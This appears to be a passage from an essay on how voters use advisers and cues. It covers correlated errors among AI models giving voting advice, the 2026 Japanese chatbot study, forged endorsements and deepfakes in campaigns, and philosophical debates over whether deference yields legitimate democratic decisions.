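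Kohli's experiment comes closest to a panel of advisers. Nine models from seven families, released in 2024 and 2025, judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The right answer was the one most often chosen by 100 people. Across 1,000 questions, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72% of the time, but would have been right about 94% of the time if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas with independent errors they would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

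Choosing models from different companies barely reduced the correlation between their errors. It averaged 0.44 for two models from OpenAI or two from Meta, and 0.39 for models from different families. The three most similar pairs all came from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

People shared errors too. Kohli estimated that ten human judges counted as between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. The comparison with models favours the humans, because their own majority defined the right answer. It suggests that replacing human advisers with models would reduce independence, though the human advisers were already well short of fully independent.

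Newer models still seem to share errors. Chen tested 67 models available in mid-2026, from leading systems such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small free ones. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, about two and a half times as many as would be expected from the correlations between pairs of models. When models give different wrong answers to a maths problem, their disagreement may warn the user, but Measure 12 has only two possible answers, so any two advisers who are both wrong also agree.

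Measure 12 depends on numerical forecasts, and the evidence on those comes from small models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 of them on rough estimates of quantities. The correlation between two models' average errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. At 0.65, averaging all 15 would be worth about as much as asking one and a half independent models. Asking the same model many times removed the random variation in its answers but left the error it made every time. The errors changed little when the researchers removed questions with suspicious answers in the answer key, which could have made the models look alike.

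The most widely discussed study of similarity between models is weaker evidence for this purpose. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and measured how close in meaning the responses were. Responses from different models had an average similarity of 71% to 82%. But answers to the same request tend to resemble each other anyway. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas also passed the first study's main threshold for similarity. Pairs from the first study still passed two to three times as often, so some of the effect may be real, but neither study compared the models with a matched group of human writers.

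A metaphor also can't be right or wrong. The study matters to voters mainly because it raises the possibility that campaigns using different chatbots will publish the same few arguments and readers will mistake the repetition for a broad consensus.

### Five models and the Japanese Communist Party

Japan's election of February 2026 showed how this could happen with voting advice. The prime minister had called it at short notice, leaving voters little time to compare the 11 parties on the national ballot. For *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) sent 36,300 requests for advice to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in the last week of the campaign. Each request described an imaginary voter's sex, region and type of area. Most also gave the voter's opinion on one issue, and the researchers had classed each opinion as left-leaning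 or right-leaning.

When the request gave no opinion, four of the five models named the Communist Party less than 2% of the time. When the voter opposed amending Japan's pacifist constitution, that share rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Left-leaning views on defence spending, a proposed espionage law and nuclear power had similar effects. But support for removing the consumption tax from food, or for admitting more foreign workers, raised the party's share by less than 6 points in every model.

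Other parties held equally left-leaning positions on the constitution and nuclear power. In *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* (2026), Hall argues that if the models had been matching voters to the closest party, they would have spread their recommendations across these parties. If three parties fit a voter equally well and five advisers each choose among them at random, all five will name the same party only one time in 81. A voter who gets the same answer from five chatbots may reasonably conclude that this party fits her much better than the others, but the chatbots may only have broken a tie in the same way.

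Miyazaki and Hall trace the convergence to the sources that the models could read, as does *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, a summary from APARC, a Stanford research centre. The Communist Party publishes its newspaper, *Akahata*, on an open website, while major Japanese news organisations try to block AI companies' software from their pages. The party's site was among the most cited sources, and models often classed its newspaper as news media. This is understandable because the paper looks like any other, but a voter who gets its claims from a chatbot may not learn that a party published them.

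The paper's additional tests make that explanation less certain. After the election, the researchers repeated the experiment with web search switched off. The pull towards the Communist Party became much weaker in two of the original models but was as strong as before, or slightly stronger, in the other two. It also persisted in newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The two versions of xAI's Grok, which showed some of the strongest effects, cited newspapers more often than party sites. The models may have already learned the content of the party's website during training, or they may link the party with pacifism more strongly than its smaller rivals. The requests also always listed the Communists ahead of two other left-wing parties, which could have helped to break ties.

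Chatbots' advice also converged in the Netherlands. Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters* reports that the country's data protection authority found popular chatbots heavily over-recommending two of 15 parties. Chatbots can also favour parties on the right, as Gemini did when its advice to German voters tilted towards the AfD.

### How people treat repeated information

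Voters could protect themselves by giving less weight to advisers who share a source. Experiments suggest that many people don't, a tendency economists call *correlation neglect*. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked people to estimate an unknown number from computer-generated clues. One group saw four independent clues. Another saw the first clue and three reports, each of which averaged the first clue with one of the others.

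Suppose the first clue is 200 and the other three are 100. The best estimate is their average, 125. The second group would see 200, 150, 150 and 150, and could work out the original clues from these. Averaging these reports gives 162.5, because the first clue gets five eighths of the weight instead of a quarter. Participants knew how the reports worked, but many made this mistake, while others corrected for the overlap.

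In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) found a similar problem with news. People read several articles that agreed about an economic forecast. They were about as confident in the forecast when all the articles relied on one original source as when each relied on a different one.

These experiments didn't involve AI, and their participants could see that the reports overlapped, so they had a better chance of allowing for it than Rosa would. If the tenants' union and the consumer association don't say which model they used, even a voter who understands the problem can't correct for it. If both used the same model, Rosa has much less reason to trust their agreement than Boudreau and McCubbins's students had to trust rival experts who agreed.

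### Rivals who start from the same mistake

One objection is that rivals want different answers. The consumer association will ask a model for the best case for Measure 12, and the power company will ask for the best case against it. Their leaflets will give opposing advice, so voters won't mistake them for a consensus.

But opposite recommendations can contain the same factual error. Suppose both sides ask a model how much evening electricity use households will move to cheaper hours, and it wrongly answers a quarter. The association says this will cut bills, and the company says it will disrupt family life. Rosa may doubt both conclusions but trust the figure, since even opponents accept it. Agreement between rivals is normally good evidence, because each has a reason to disprove the other's figures if it can, but it is weaker evidence if neither has looked outside the model.

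Competition still gives some protection. The company has a reason to check any figure that hurts its campaign, and if it finds a mistake, it will tell voters. Errors are most likely to survive when both sides can use them or neither side has noticed them. Changing the model's instructions may not help much with these errors. Kohli found that rewording the request left the models' errors about as correlated as before, and *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that giving a model different strategies for solving maths problems did not bring the hoped-for benefit. Neither study tested requests for opposite conclusions, which might at least turn up different facts.

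Shared sources also existed long before AI. Two newspapers may print the same news agency's story, and every campaign may depend on one government forecast. But readers can often see the agency's name, and specialists can question the forecast's authors, while a chatbot's contribution usually goes uncredited. One model can also advise on tax, hospitals and electricity in the same week, so a weakness in its reasoning could affect many measures that different experts used to advise on.

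### What survives of the theorem

Advisers can be influenced by the same source and still make independent errors. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, argues that under some conditions, deferring to opinion leaders can make people more accurate without making their errors correlated. For example, two economists who learned forecasting from the same good textbook may both improve from 60% to 80% accuracy while still making separate mistakes. Advisers who use AI to learn a method or find data may benefit in the same way, provided the data is sound, but those who copy an AI's answer will also copy any mistakes in it.

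Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, prove a version of the theorem that allows for common influences. A question is misleading when the available evidence points most people to the wrong answer. If questions are more often helpful than misleading, larger groups still do better than smaller ones but never become infallible.

Suppose each adviser has an 87.5% chance of being right on nine questions in ten, but only a 12.5% chance on the tenth, where the evidence they share is misleading. Each adviser is right 80% of the time overall. If their mistakes on any given question are otherwise independent, a majority of three is right 86.6% of the time. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 90%, because a very large group is almost always wrong on the misleading questions. That limit holds however many advisers read the same evidence,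 though better evidence can raise it.

A shared model may also be worth using, despite the shared errors, if it is accurate enough. A model that is right 95% of the time is right more often than a majority of three independent advisers who are each right 80% of the time. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) examine the objections to letting everyone rely on one algorithm, mainly in hiring, and find most of them unconvincing. They accept that several different algorithms provide more information than one, but only if that one is no better than each of the alternatives. They add that one system could combine several algorithms and do at least as well, though they are unsure whether this is practical.

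Combining the answers of current models is often disappointing. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4% of the questions at least one of 15 models was right, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models were wrong on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

When advisers all rely on the same AI model, even a very accurate one, voters lose the warning that disagreement provides. Three independent advisers who are each right 80% of the time will disagree on 48% of questions. When they all agree, they are right more than 98% of the time, so Rosa can rely on their agreement and look more closely when they disagree. Three advisers who repeat a 95% accurate model always agree, including on the one question in 20 where they are all wrong.

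Rosa therefore gains more from a new kind of evidence than from another endorsement on the leaflet. Suppose three groups recommend a Yes because of one model that is right 80% of the time. A fourth group using that model would leave her confidence at 80%. A retired engineer who has studied household bills in a state that already charges by the hour might be right only 70% of the time. But if his mistakes are independent of the model's, a Yes from him should raise her confidence to 90%, and a No should lower it to 63%.

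## Fabricated endorsements

The retired engineer's Yes should raise Rosa's confidence only if he really said Yes. A forger can make up an endorsement without involving the adviser. Suppose that three days before the vote, Rosa receives a leaflet that carries the consumer association's logo and advises her to vote No on Measure 12. She follows it because she believes that the association understands electricity prices and wants what she wants. Both beliefs are true, but the association didn't write the leaflet.

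A voter who trusts nobody would ignore a leaflet forged in an association's name, so the forgery works best on people who have taken the trouble to find a good adviser. Forgers therefore gain most by imitating the most trustworthy sources. The risk of losing members keeps the association honest, but it doesn't deter forgers, because the association is the one that loses members if the forged advice turns out badly.

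An invented endorsement attributes a position to a real person or group that never took it. A cloned voice does the same with an AI copy of the person's speech. A fake organisation holds the position on its leaflet, but its name misleads voters about who is behind it, as with the insurers' front groups in 1988. A fake voter guide imitates a format that voters trust, such as a party's official list of recommendations. Rosa can expose an invented endorsement or a cloned voice by asking the supposed endorser, but a fake organisation would confirm the position on its leaflet.

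### How many forgeries it takes

Suppose genuine cues are right with probability r, and a share f of the cues Rosa sees are forgeries. In the worst case, every forgery points to the option that is worse for her. A cue is then right only if it is genuine and correct, which has probability

(1 − f)r.

If r is 0.8, this falls below one half once f exceeds 0.375. Beyond that point Rosa would do better to toss a coin.

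Real forgers want a particular result, which may happen to suit Rosa, so their advice need not always be wrong. If they reverse what the trusted source would have said, their advice is right whenever the source is wrong, which is 20% of the time. If their aims have nothing to do with her interests, their advice is right half the time.

| Share of cues forged | Forgeries always wrong | Forgeries reverse the real advice | Forgeries right half the time |
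|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| 20% | 64% | 68% | 74% |
| 37.5% | 50% | 57.5% | 68.8% |
| 50% | 40% | 50% | 65% |

The relevant figure is the share of forgeries among the cues a particular voter sees and uses. Forgeries might make up 1% of all endorsements in a state and still be the only advice some households receive in the last weekend of the campaign.

### Slate mailers and borrowed names

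Californians have long received endorsements of doubtful origin on slate mailers, postcards on which a group, often with a bland name, recommends candidates and positions on ballot measures. The practice goes back to at least the 1950s, according to Local News Matters' *Slated for deception* (2020). Some mailers reflect their organisers' political values, but many organisers sell places on the list. Rosa may learn little from a paid recommendation beyond which campaign could afford it.

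California requires slate mailer organisations to report what they receive and spend (Fair Political Practices Commission, *Campaign Manual 7*, 2024), but the rules don't cover federal elections. In 2020 the state legislator Lorena Gonzalez wanted each endorsement labelled with who had paid for it. She also wanted the groups to disclose how many members they had, according to CalMatters' *Slated for deception*, because a name like "Senior Citizens for a Clean Environment" might not belong to a real organisation.

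Other groups borrow a party's name. In one California county, the "San Benito Democrats for Slow Growth" spent $14,000 on mailers and door hangers. BenitoLink's *FPPC looking into slow growth group* describes a resident who found that the group and the county's official Democratic committee had endorsed different candidates, and wondered whether the Democrats were backing everyone. In Arizona, an unregistered committee called Turn AZ Blue PAC ran an advertisement against a Democratic candidate for Congress in 2024. Copper Courier (2024) reported that Republicans in Texas operated the committee, which had spent several thousand dollars on its attacks.

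California has a Truth in Endorsements Law against misleading uses of party names, but disputes continue. In May 2026 the state Republican Party demanded that Assembly member Carl DeMaio's organisation, Reform California, stop sending voter guides. In its letter, the party accused him of making a privately controlled slate mailer look official, according to *State Republican Party sends cease and desist letter to Carl DeMaio* (Raftery, 2026).

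### Taylor Swift and the Biden call

AI makes it easier to forge a specific person's support. In August 2024 Donald Trump posted images on his platform Truth Social suggesting that the singer Taylor Swift and her fans supported him, and added "I accept!" At least some of the images were made with AI. Trump said that other people had created them, and some had already circulated on X, where one carried a "satire" label. His post exposed them to millions of followers. Swift did not sue, but three weeks later she endorsed Kamala Harris and said the false endorsement had made her want to state her real voting plans.

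Swift had hundreds of millions of followers, so she could reach at least as many people as the forgery had. A local consumer association has no such audience, and it might not learn about a forged leaflet until its members had voted.

The cloned Biden call of January 2024 left less time for a reply, because it reached thousands of voters two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary. An AI copy of President Biden's voice encouraged them not to vote in it. The political consultant Steve Kramer organised the calls and, according to Perkins Coie, admitted doing so without the knowledge of his client, Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden. The calls displayed the phone number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who reported them to the authorities.

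The federal communications regulator, the FCC (2024), proposed a $6 million fine for faking the caller's number and imposed it that September. Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million (WBUR, 2024). But a jury acquitted Kramer of every criminal charge, including voter suppression and impersonating a candidate (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025). The defence argued, among other things, that the message never gave Biden's name, but listeners didn't need it because they recognised the voice.

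### Endorsements in the 2026 campaigns

A misleading endorsement can be made without AI. Before Virginia's referendum of April 21, 2026, on letting the legislature redraw congressional districts, voters received mailers that showed Barack Obama's picture with the words "Vote No", although he supported a Yes vote. According to WTOP's *Virginia's redistricting fight ramps up* (2026), the mailers quoted a real statement he had made six years earlier against gerrymandering, the drawing of districts to favour one party. The Enterprise names Justice for Democracy PAC as the sender. Other mailers quoted him as saying "Let voters decide, not politicians", a line that ARLnow's *Misleading anti-redistricting mailers prompt outcry from AG Jones, Virginia NAACP* traced to an advertisement for the Yes side.

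Virginia's Democratic attorney general and the civil rights group NAACP denounced the mailers. The attorney general's office said that a group backed by the investor Peter Thiel had put $2.5 million into the campaign behind them. A voter who checked the quotations would have found that Obama had said those words, so to discover the deception she would have had to check his position on this referendum.

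Blue signs reading "Democrats for Biggs" appeared around Phoenix, Arizona, in September 2026, supporting Andy Biggs, the Republican candidate for governor. Gomez (2026), in *La letra pequeña detrás de “Demócratas por Biggs”*, found that a conservative committee, Turning Point PAC, was behind them. The supposed Democrats shown online had left the party years before. Two Turning Point activists had also posted an AI-generated image that closely resembled Lorena Austin, a progressive Democratic legislator, posing with Spanish-language versions of the signs.

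Austin quickly made clear, with help from AI detection tools, that the pictures were fake, and threatened to sue. The activists deleted their posts. Beck (2026) reported in *Complaints filed against Turning Point's 'Democrats for Biggs' campaign signs* that the signs led to complaints to Arizona's Secretary of State. One Chandler resident claimed to have seen the signs at almost every intersection on a morning trip, but nobody published a count of the people who saw the AI image.

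Most of the AI advertising in the 2026 midterms attacked opponents instead of inventing supporters. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) cites a count of 220 AI-generated ads, mostly from Republicans, backed by $137 million as of October 11. Attack ads can also forge a cue, since voters use what candidates say to predict what they will do. Wisconsin congressman Derrick Van Orden posted a video in which an AI version of his opponent, Rebecca Cooke, promised to exploit corruption. She had never said it, and her lawyers demanded that he stop, according to *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026).

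Counts of calls, signs and dollars measure exposure, and none of these cases comes with good evidence of an effect on votes. Biden won the New Hampshire primary. Virginia's referendum passed by 51% to 49%, as Bloomberg Government's *Virginia Redistricting Vote Boosts House Democrats’ Majority Bid* (2026) reported. If about one voter in a hundred had switched from Yes to No, the vote would have tied, so a forgery with a small effect could decide a contest that close. But the result doesn't show whether the mailers changed anyone's mind, or whether the outcry over them won votes for the Yes side.

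### Detection, corrections and labels

People are poor at recognising fakes. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) combined 56 papers and found an average accuracy of about 56%, which was not statistically distinguishable from guessing. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised a cloned voice as AI-made only about 60% of the time. Participants in such experiments know that some of the material is fake, while someone answering a phone call probably isn't looking for signs of it. The generators have also improved since most of these studies.

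Video may not be much more deceptive than older formats, though. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger tested invented scandals on 5,750 Americans. Up to half believed a fake video, but text and audio versions of the same story were about as convincing. This suggests a leaflet with a false quotation could do as much damage as a cloned voice.

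A fake can still influence people after they are warned about it. Clark and Lewandowsky, in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a fabricated confession. Many who were told it was fake, and believed the warning, still used it when judging the person's guilt. Corrections may work better for endorsements. A confession can leave people suspecting that the person did something wrong, but once Rosa accepts that the association never recommended a No vote, she has no reason left to vote that way.

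The correction still has to reach the voter. If a forged call misleads 10,000 people, and the correction reaches 60% of them and convinces 90% of those it reaches, 4,600 remain misled.

Labels on AI-generated content have mixed effects. In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, Wittenberg and colleagues (2025) tested several labels on misleading AI-generated images. All the labels made people less likely to believe the claims, but a label that only identified the image as AI-made had little effect on whether people expected to share or otherwise engage with the post. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that the label lowered trust in true headlines as well as false ones.

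Rosa needs to know whether the endorser agreed to the endorsement. How it was produced is often irrelevant. The association might use AI to translate a genuine recommendation into Spanish, while a forger might type a false one by hand. A label that mentions AI would warn her about the genuine recommendation but not the forgery.

### When voters doubt genuine endorsements

Forgeries can harm even voters who never believe one, because suspicion of forgery can lead them to reject genuine advice. Suppose Rosa thinks No is 70% likely to be the better vote, then receives a genuine recommendation of Yes from a source that is right 80% of the time. She should switch to Yes. But if she suspects that half of all such messages are forgeries that are right half the time, she should expect the message to be right only 65% of the time and stay with No.

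Nate Persily of Stanford considers this kind of doubt a bigger danger than people falling for fakes. He warns in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) that bad actors can dismiss something real as another deepfake. For example, a politician who was recorded privately promising a union that she would support Measure 12 could later claim that the recording was AI-made.

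*The Liar's Dividend*, by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, reports five experiments that tested such denials with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians gained support by dismissing true text reports of a scandal as misinformation, but the tactic mostly failed against video. The experiments took place before convincing AI video became cheap and common, so video may now be easier to deny.

### State laws and the courts

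By October 2026, four states prohibited some uses of deepfakes in political advertising and 27 more required disclosure, according to Solender. No federal law specifically regulated AI-generated political advertisements. Many of the state laws aim to protect candidates from attacks, so they are poorly suited to forged endorsements. One Arizona bill, as published by the Arizona Legislature, requires disclosure for deepfakes that depict a candidate and are intended to injure the candidate's reputation. A fake recommendation from the head of a consumer association does not depict a candidate, and its maker relies on her good reputation.

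Another Arizona law fits better because it lets candidates and other citizens sue over digital impersonations of themselves, mainly to get a court to declare the material fake, as Taft's *Emergency Act Signed into Law To Prevent Digital Impersonation* explains. Voters need to know this, and the declaration helps them if it comes before they vote.

Broader laws have conflicted with the First Amendment, which protects political speech even when it is false or misleading. California's AB 2839 allowed anyone who received materially deceptive election content to sue for damages. Judge John Mendez struck it down in August 2025. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reports that he accepted the state's interest in honest elections but found the law was not the least restrictive way to protect it. The law also forced people to speak by requiring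 them to label satire.

The same judge had already rejected AB 2655, which would have made large platforms remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported. According to HLLI's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by lawyers for some of the plaintiffs, he found that this law conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from responsibility for what users post. California appealed, and both sides had filed briefs by March 2026.

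In Montana, a political committee altered photographs of candidates by adding pride flags and preferred pronouns, in effect inventing cues about their politics. On September 16, 2026, a federal court blocked the state from enforcing its deepfake law against the committee and its treasurer. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* reports that the court considered protecting elections a compelling interest but found that the law restricted more speech than that interest required. The injunction was preliminary and covered only those two plaintiffs.

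These rulings leave more room for rules about who is speaking than for rules about what people may say. The FCC, for example, fined Kramer for using a false phone number, which didn't require a regulator to judge the message. But the fine came eight months after the primary, and a forger abroad might never pay one.

### Signed messages and endorsement lists

The association could prove that a recording or leaflet came from it by signing each one it publishes with a secret digital key. Anyone could then use a matching public key to confirm that the association had signed the file and that nobody had changed it since. Content Credentials, a standard for marking the origin of media, attaches signed records of this kind to images, audio and video.

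A valid signature is good evidence that a message is genuine, but a missing one is little evidence of forgery as long as most genuine messages are unsigned. Screenshots and some platforms remove signatures, and a phone call or printed leaflet may never have had one. A signature also identifies only the key's owner, so a front group with a misleading name could validly sign its own leaflets.

A simpler remedy is a public list of endorsements on the association's website. Rosa should type in the address herself, because a forged leaflet could direct her to a forged site. Suppose 37.5% of the cues she receives are forgeries that always point the wrong way. If she checked a random half of her cues and discarded the forgeries she found, the cues she kept would be right 62% of the time, up from 50% without checking. If she checked every cue, they would be right 80% of the time.

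Election officials could do some of this checking for her. California ballots now include short lists of supporters and opponents beside statewide measures, taken from the official arguments for and against. Every voter therefore has the cue at hand when deciding, which is when a last-minute forgery would otherwise be hardest to correct. An official list can confirm that a group took a position, but it can't show what the group wants.

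## Whether following advice counts as deciding

Suppose every endorsement on Rosa's leaflet is genuine, the advice is sound, and she votes exactly as she would have after a month of study. By the emulation standard, she has chosen competently. But while leaving her brakes to a mechanic is a decision about her own car, voting for Measure 12 on the consumer association's word helps impose a law that changes the bills of people who voted the other way and may not trust the association. A decision is *legitimate* if those who make it have the right to impose it on people who disagree, and some philosophers doubt that good advice is enough to give voters that right.

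### Lafont's objection to blind deference

Cristina Lafont argues in her book *Democracy without Shortcuts* that citizens govern themselves only if they can endorse the laws they live under as their own, which they can't do if they defer blindly. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, a reply to critics, Lafont (2020) explains that someone defers blindly if she has no reason to expect the decisions of the person she defers to to match those she would make herself if she had the relevant information.

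This is more lenient than the book's title suggests. Rosa may know nothing about electricity pricing, but if she has grounds to think the consumer association wants what she wants, Lafont doesn't consider her deference blind, even if she is mistaken about the association. Lafont accepts that information shortcuts can be perfectly compatible with democracy, but is stricter about advisers whom people trust only to be right. Rosa might have excellent evidence that a group usually finds the correct answer and still have no reason to think its answer will fit her values.

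Self-government requires more than matching values, since a dictator might happen to want what Rosa wants. In *Defending Democratic Participation Against Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont therefore presents the absence of blind deference as a minimal condition for democracy.

Lafont thinks voters who simply copy a minipublic's majority fail this condition. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017), she points out that someone who trusts the charity Oxfam on poverty relief can't also trust the Chamber of Commerce when it recommends the opposite. A panel that represents the whole electorate includes people who agree with Oxfam and people who agree with the Chamber. Until Rosa knows which side won and why, she can't tell whether the majority shares her values. If she finds out by reading the panel's reasons, she is relying on her own judgement, which Lafont welcomes.

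A verdict without reasons also gives a voter little basis for making the decision her own. As Lafont puts it, "You may blindly obey decisions but you cannot blindly make them your own." Suppose a panel concludes that the law should allow gene editing of human embryos. Its members may believe that the editing is harmless, or that it is dangerous but saves enough lives to justify the danger. A voter who accepts the second reason has to consider whether she would accept similar risks elsewhere, but she can't tell from the verdict alone which reason she has endorsed.

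Copying can harm other people too. Lafont imagines a proposal that would have won 65% of the vote but wins 80% because people with no opinion follow the panel. Its opponents then seem to face an overwhelming consensus, although the extra voters never considered the question.

### Trust as a judgement

MacKenzie and Warren argued in 2012 that people who lack the time to study an issue can reasonably follow a panel's recommendation. Warren and Gastil developed the idea, arguing that deciding to trust someone is itself a judgement, which a citizen can make well or badly. If she has good reason to think that a panel is competent and shares her interests, she can stop monitoring it and spend her time on questions where she trusts nobody.

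Their main example is British Columbia, Canada. In 2004 the province chose an assembly of 170 citizens, almost at random, to review its voting system. After ten months, more than 90% of the members backed a complicated alternative called the single transferable vote. Most voters knew little about this system, but those who knew more about the assembly were more likely to support its proposal. About three fifths of voters mainly wanted to know whether the members were people like themselves with the public interest in mind. A more educated group also asked whether the members were competent. In the 2005 referendum, 57.7% voted Yes, just short of the required 60%.

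When a panel's vote is as lopsided as this assembly's or Oregon's 21–3, a voter has more reason to think the majority shares her values than to think the minority does, at least if she has no idea how she differs from other people. Lafont claims that citizens have no such reason, but she accepts similar reasoning about elections. Lafont holds that someone who defers to majority rule because a proof shows that it gives people their way most often isn't deferring blindly. Copying a nearly unanimous panel for the same kind of reason shouldn't count as blind either.

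The argument works less well for people who have reason to think they are unusual. Suppose a panel of 24 matches the electorate and supports a housing law by 18 votes to 6. Its 20 homeowners favour the law 17 to 3, and its four renters oppose it 3 to 1. Copying the majority would give 75% of all voters the choice they would have made if they had studied the law as the panel did, but only 25% of renters. If the panel publishes only the total, renters can't tell that most of the renters on it opposed the law.

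Voters can also withdraw their trust. As Lafont reads the political theorist Jane Mansbridge, people who authorise someone to decide for them aren't deferring blindly as long as they can revoke that authority. Lafont answers that citizens who hand all decisions to a dictator don't live in a democracy just because they can take the power back later. A referendum voter is in a better position because she can reject a panel's advice before it has any effect. But she will do so only if something makes her doubt it, so the right to withdraw protects her best when she also hears from critics.

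British Columbia voted again in 2009, and the Yes share fell to 39%. Warren and Gastil argue that this happened because the public had forgotten the assembly and so had lost the cue. Other things may have changed in four years, but if Warren and Gastil are right, the result also supports Lafont, because many of the Yes voters in 2005 had apparently adopted the assembly's conclusion without acquiring reasons that would stay with them once the assembly was forgotten.

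Lafont makes this point about criminal sentencing. The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed a commission of experts and citizens to oversee sentences, so that politicians could not exploit public anger after a horrific crime. Lafont replies that such a commission would leave the public as easy to manipulate as before. By contrast, politicians would struggle to bring back the death penalty in Europe, because most Europeans have settled their own view of it. Lafont would therefore use panels to reopen arguments. When an informed panel disagrees with the public, people in the minority can cite its conclusion and demand that everyone reconsider.

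That takes time, which MacKenzie and Warren wanted to save, and nobody can look again at every question on a long ballot. But panels shouldn't take the public's trust for granted. Ballangé (2024), in *Should Citizens Trust their Randomly Selected Peers?*, warns that supporters of these panels have underestimated what such trust requires and risk a backlash.

### Citizens choose the aims, experts the means

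Christiano (2020), in *The Possibility of Democratic Participation*, finds Lafont's arguments against rule by randomly chosen citizens good but insufficient. Christiano reconciles democracy with specialised knowledge differently, by having citizens choose society's aims and how to trade them off, while the rest of the state works out how to achieve them. Christiano divides the work this way because some people clearly know more than others about power grids, but nobody has uncontroversial expertise in what a society should want. Christiano adds that citizens' control is seriously incomplete unless they can be reasonably confident that the state is pursuing the aims they chose.

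Ballot measures don't fit this scheme well, because citizens vote on the means. Choosing the means can also involve a choice of aims that nobody has pointed out. Suppose ambulances in Rosa's county take an average of 9 minutes to reach the 90,000 people in the city and 15 minutes to reach the 10,000 in a valley, where Rosa and her mother live. Everyone wants faster ambulances. Planners recommend moving most of the stations into the city, which would cut the average wait there to 6 minutes and raise it in the valley to 30. If everyone is equally likely to need an ambulance, the county's average wait would fall from 9.6 minutes to 8.4.

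The planners' arithmetic is correct, and they achieved the aim as they understood it. But by measuring speed with an average, they also decided that saving 90,000 people 3 minutes each justifies making 10,000 people wait 15 minutes longer. Like the economists who treated a dollar as equally important to everyone, they built a judgement about fairness into their advice.

In Christiano's scheme, this judgement belongs to the voters, who are supposed to choose trade-offs precisely enough to guide policy. But the voters didn't know about the trade-off until the planners had compared the options, and they can't settle every such conflict in advance. The experts therefore have to report the value judgements they come across, and voters need someone who will notice if the experts don't. Noticing doesn't require understanding the planners' model. An association of valley residents could do it by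 looking up the valley's new waiting time.

### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Experts can at least explain their choice if somebody asks. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher worries about public decisions that nobody can explain. *Algocracy* is his term for a system in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part. He argues that legitimate procedures must allow people to participate in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both. He concludes that this reliance threatens legitimacy, even if the decisions get better.

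Danaher adapts this from the philosopher David Estlund, who argued that experts don't gain the right to rule just because they would decide well. People subject to a decision need reasons they can follow. To show how people can lose understanding, Danaher describes Amazon warehouses where an algorithm puts goods wherever there is space. The workers understand why this is efficient, but they can't find anything without the algorithm.

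Danaher thinks public authorities owe people more than that. If an algorithm selects taxpayers for an audit, they should be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, not just know that it usually finds tax evaders. They don't need to follow every calculation. Commercial secrecy can prevent this scrutiny. So can machine learning, because the system develops its own rules from data and even its programmers may be unable to explain a result.

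The obvious remedies also have problems. If specialists review the algorithm, ordinary citizens depend on the specialists instead. If everyone gets a personal AI assistant, they may just obey it. Danaher notes that top chess players could be at a disadvantage when paired with a computer because they were too inclined to second-guess it. A voter who gets the best results by accepting whatever her assistant recommends hasn't gained much understanding.

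Danaher doesn't conclude that governments should give up algorithms, which can find tax evasion that understaffed agencies miss and might, if carefully designed, be less biased than officials. These benefits may justify some loss of understanding.

The strongest reply is that people already live under laws they can't understand. Few taxpayers understand the tax code, and if this alone made a law illegitimate, hardly any modern government would be legitimate. Danaher regards living under such laws as a compromise that people should overcome if they can. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (Volkov, 2025) answers more precisely that opacity can undermine legitimacy, but only because it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations towards them. For example, a taxpayer who never learns why an algorithm selected her for an audit may be unable to appeal against a mistake. A fresh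 hearing before an official who gives reasons could restore her ability to appeal, even if nobody explained the algorithm.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* goes further and suggests that algorithms don't seem subject to these obligations in the relevant sense, so critics need new grounds for calling rule by algorithm illegitimate. This matters less in a referendum, because the parties and officials who choose to put an AI system's plan before the voters still owe the public a justification for it.

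### What people regard as legitimate

Experiments can show whether people accept a decision as fair, but not whether it is fair, which Lafont insists only arguments can settle. Acceptance still matters, because a democracy depends on losers going along with the result.

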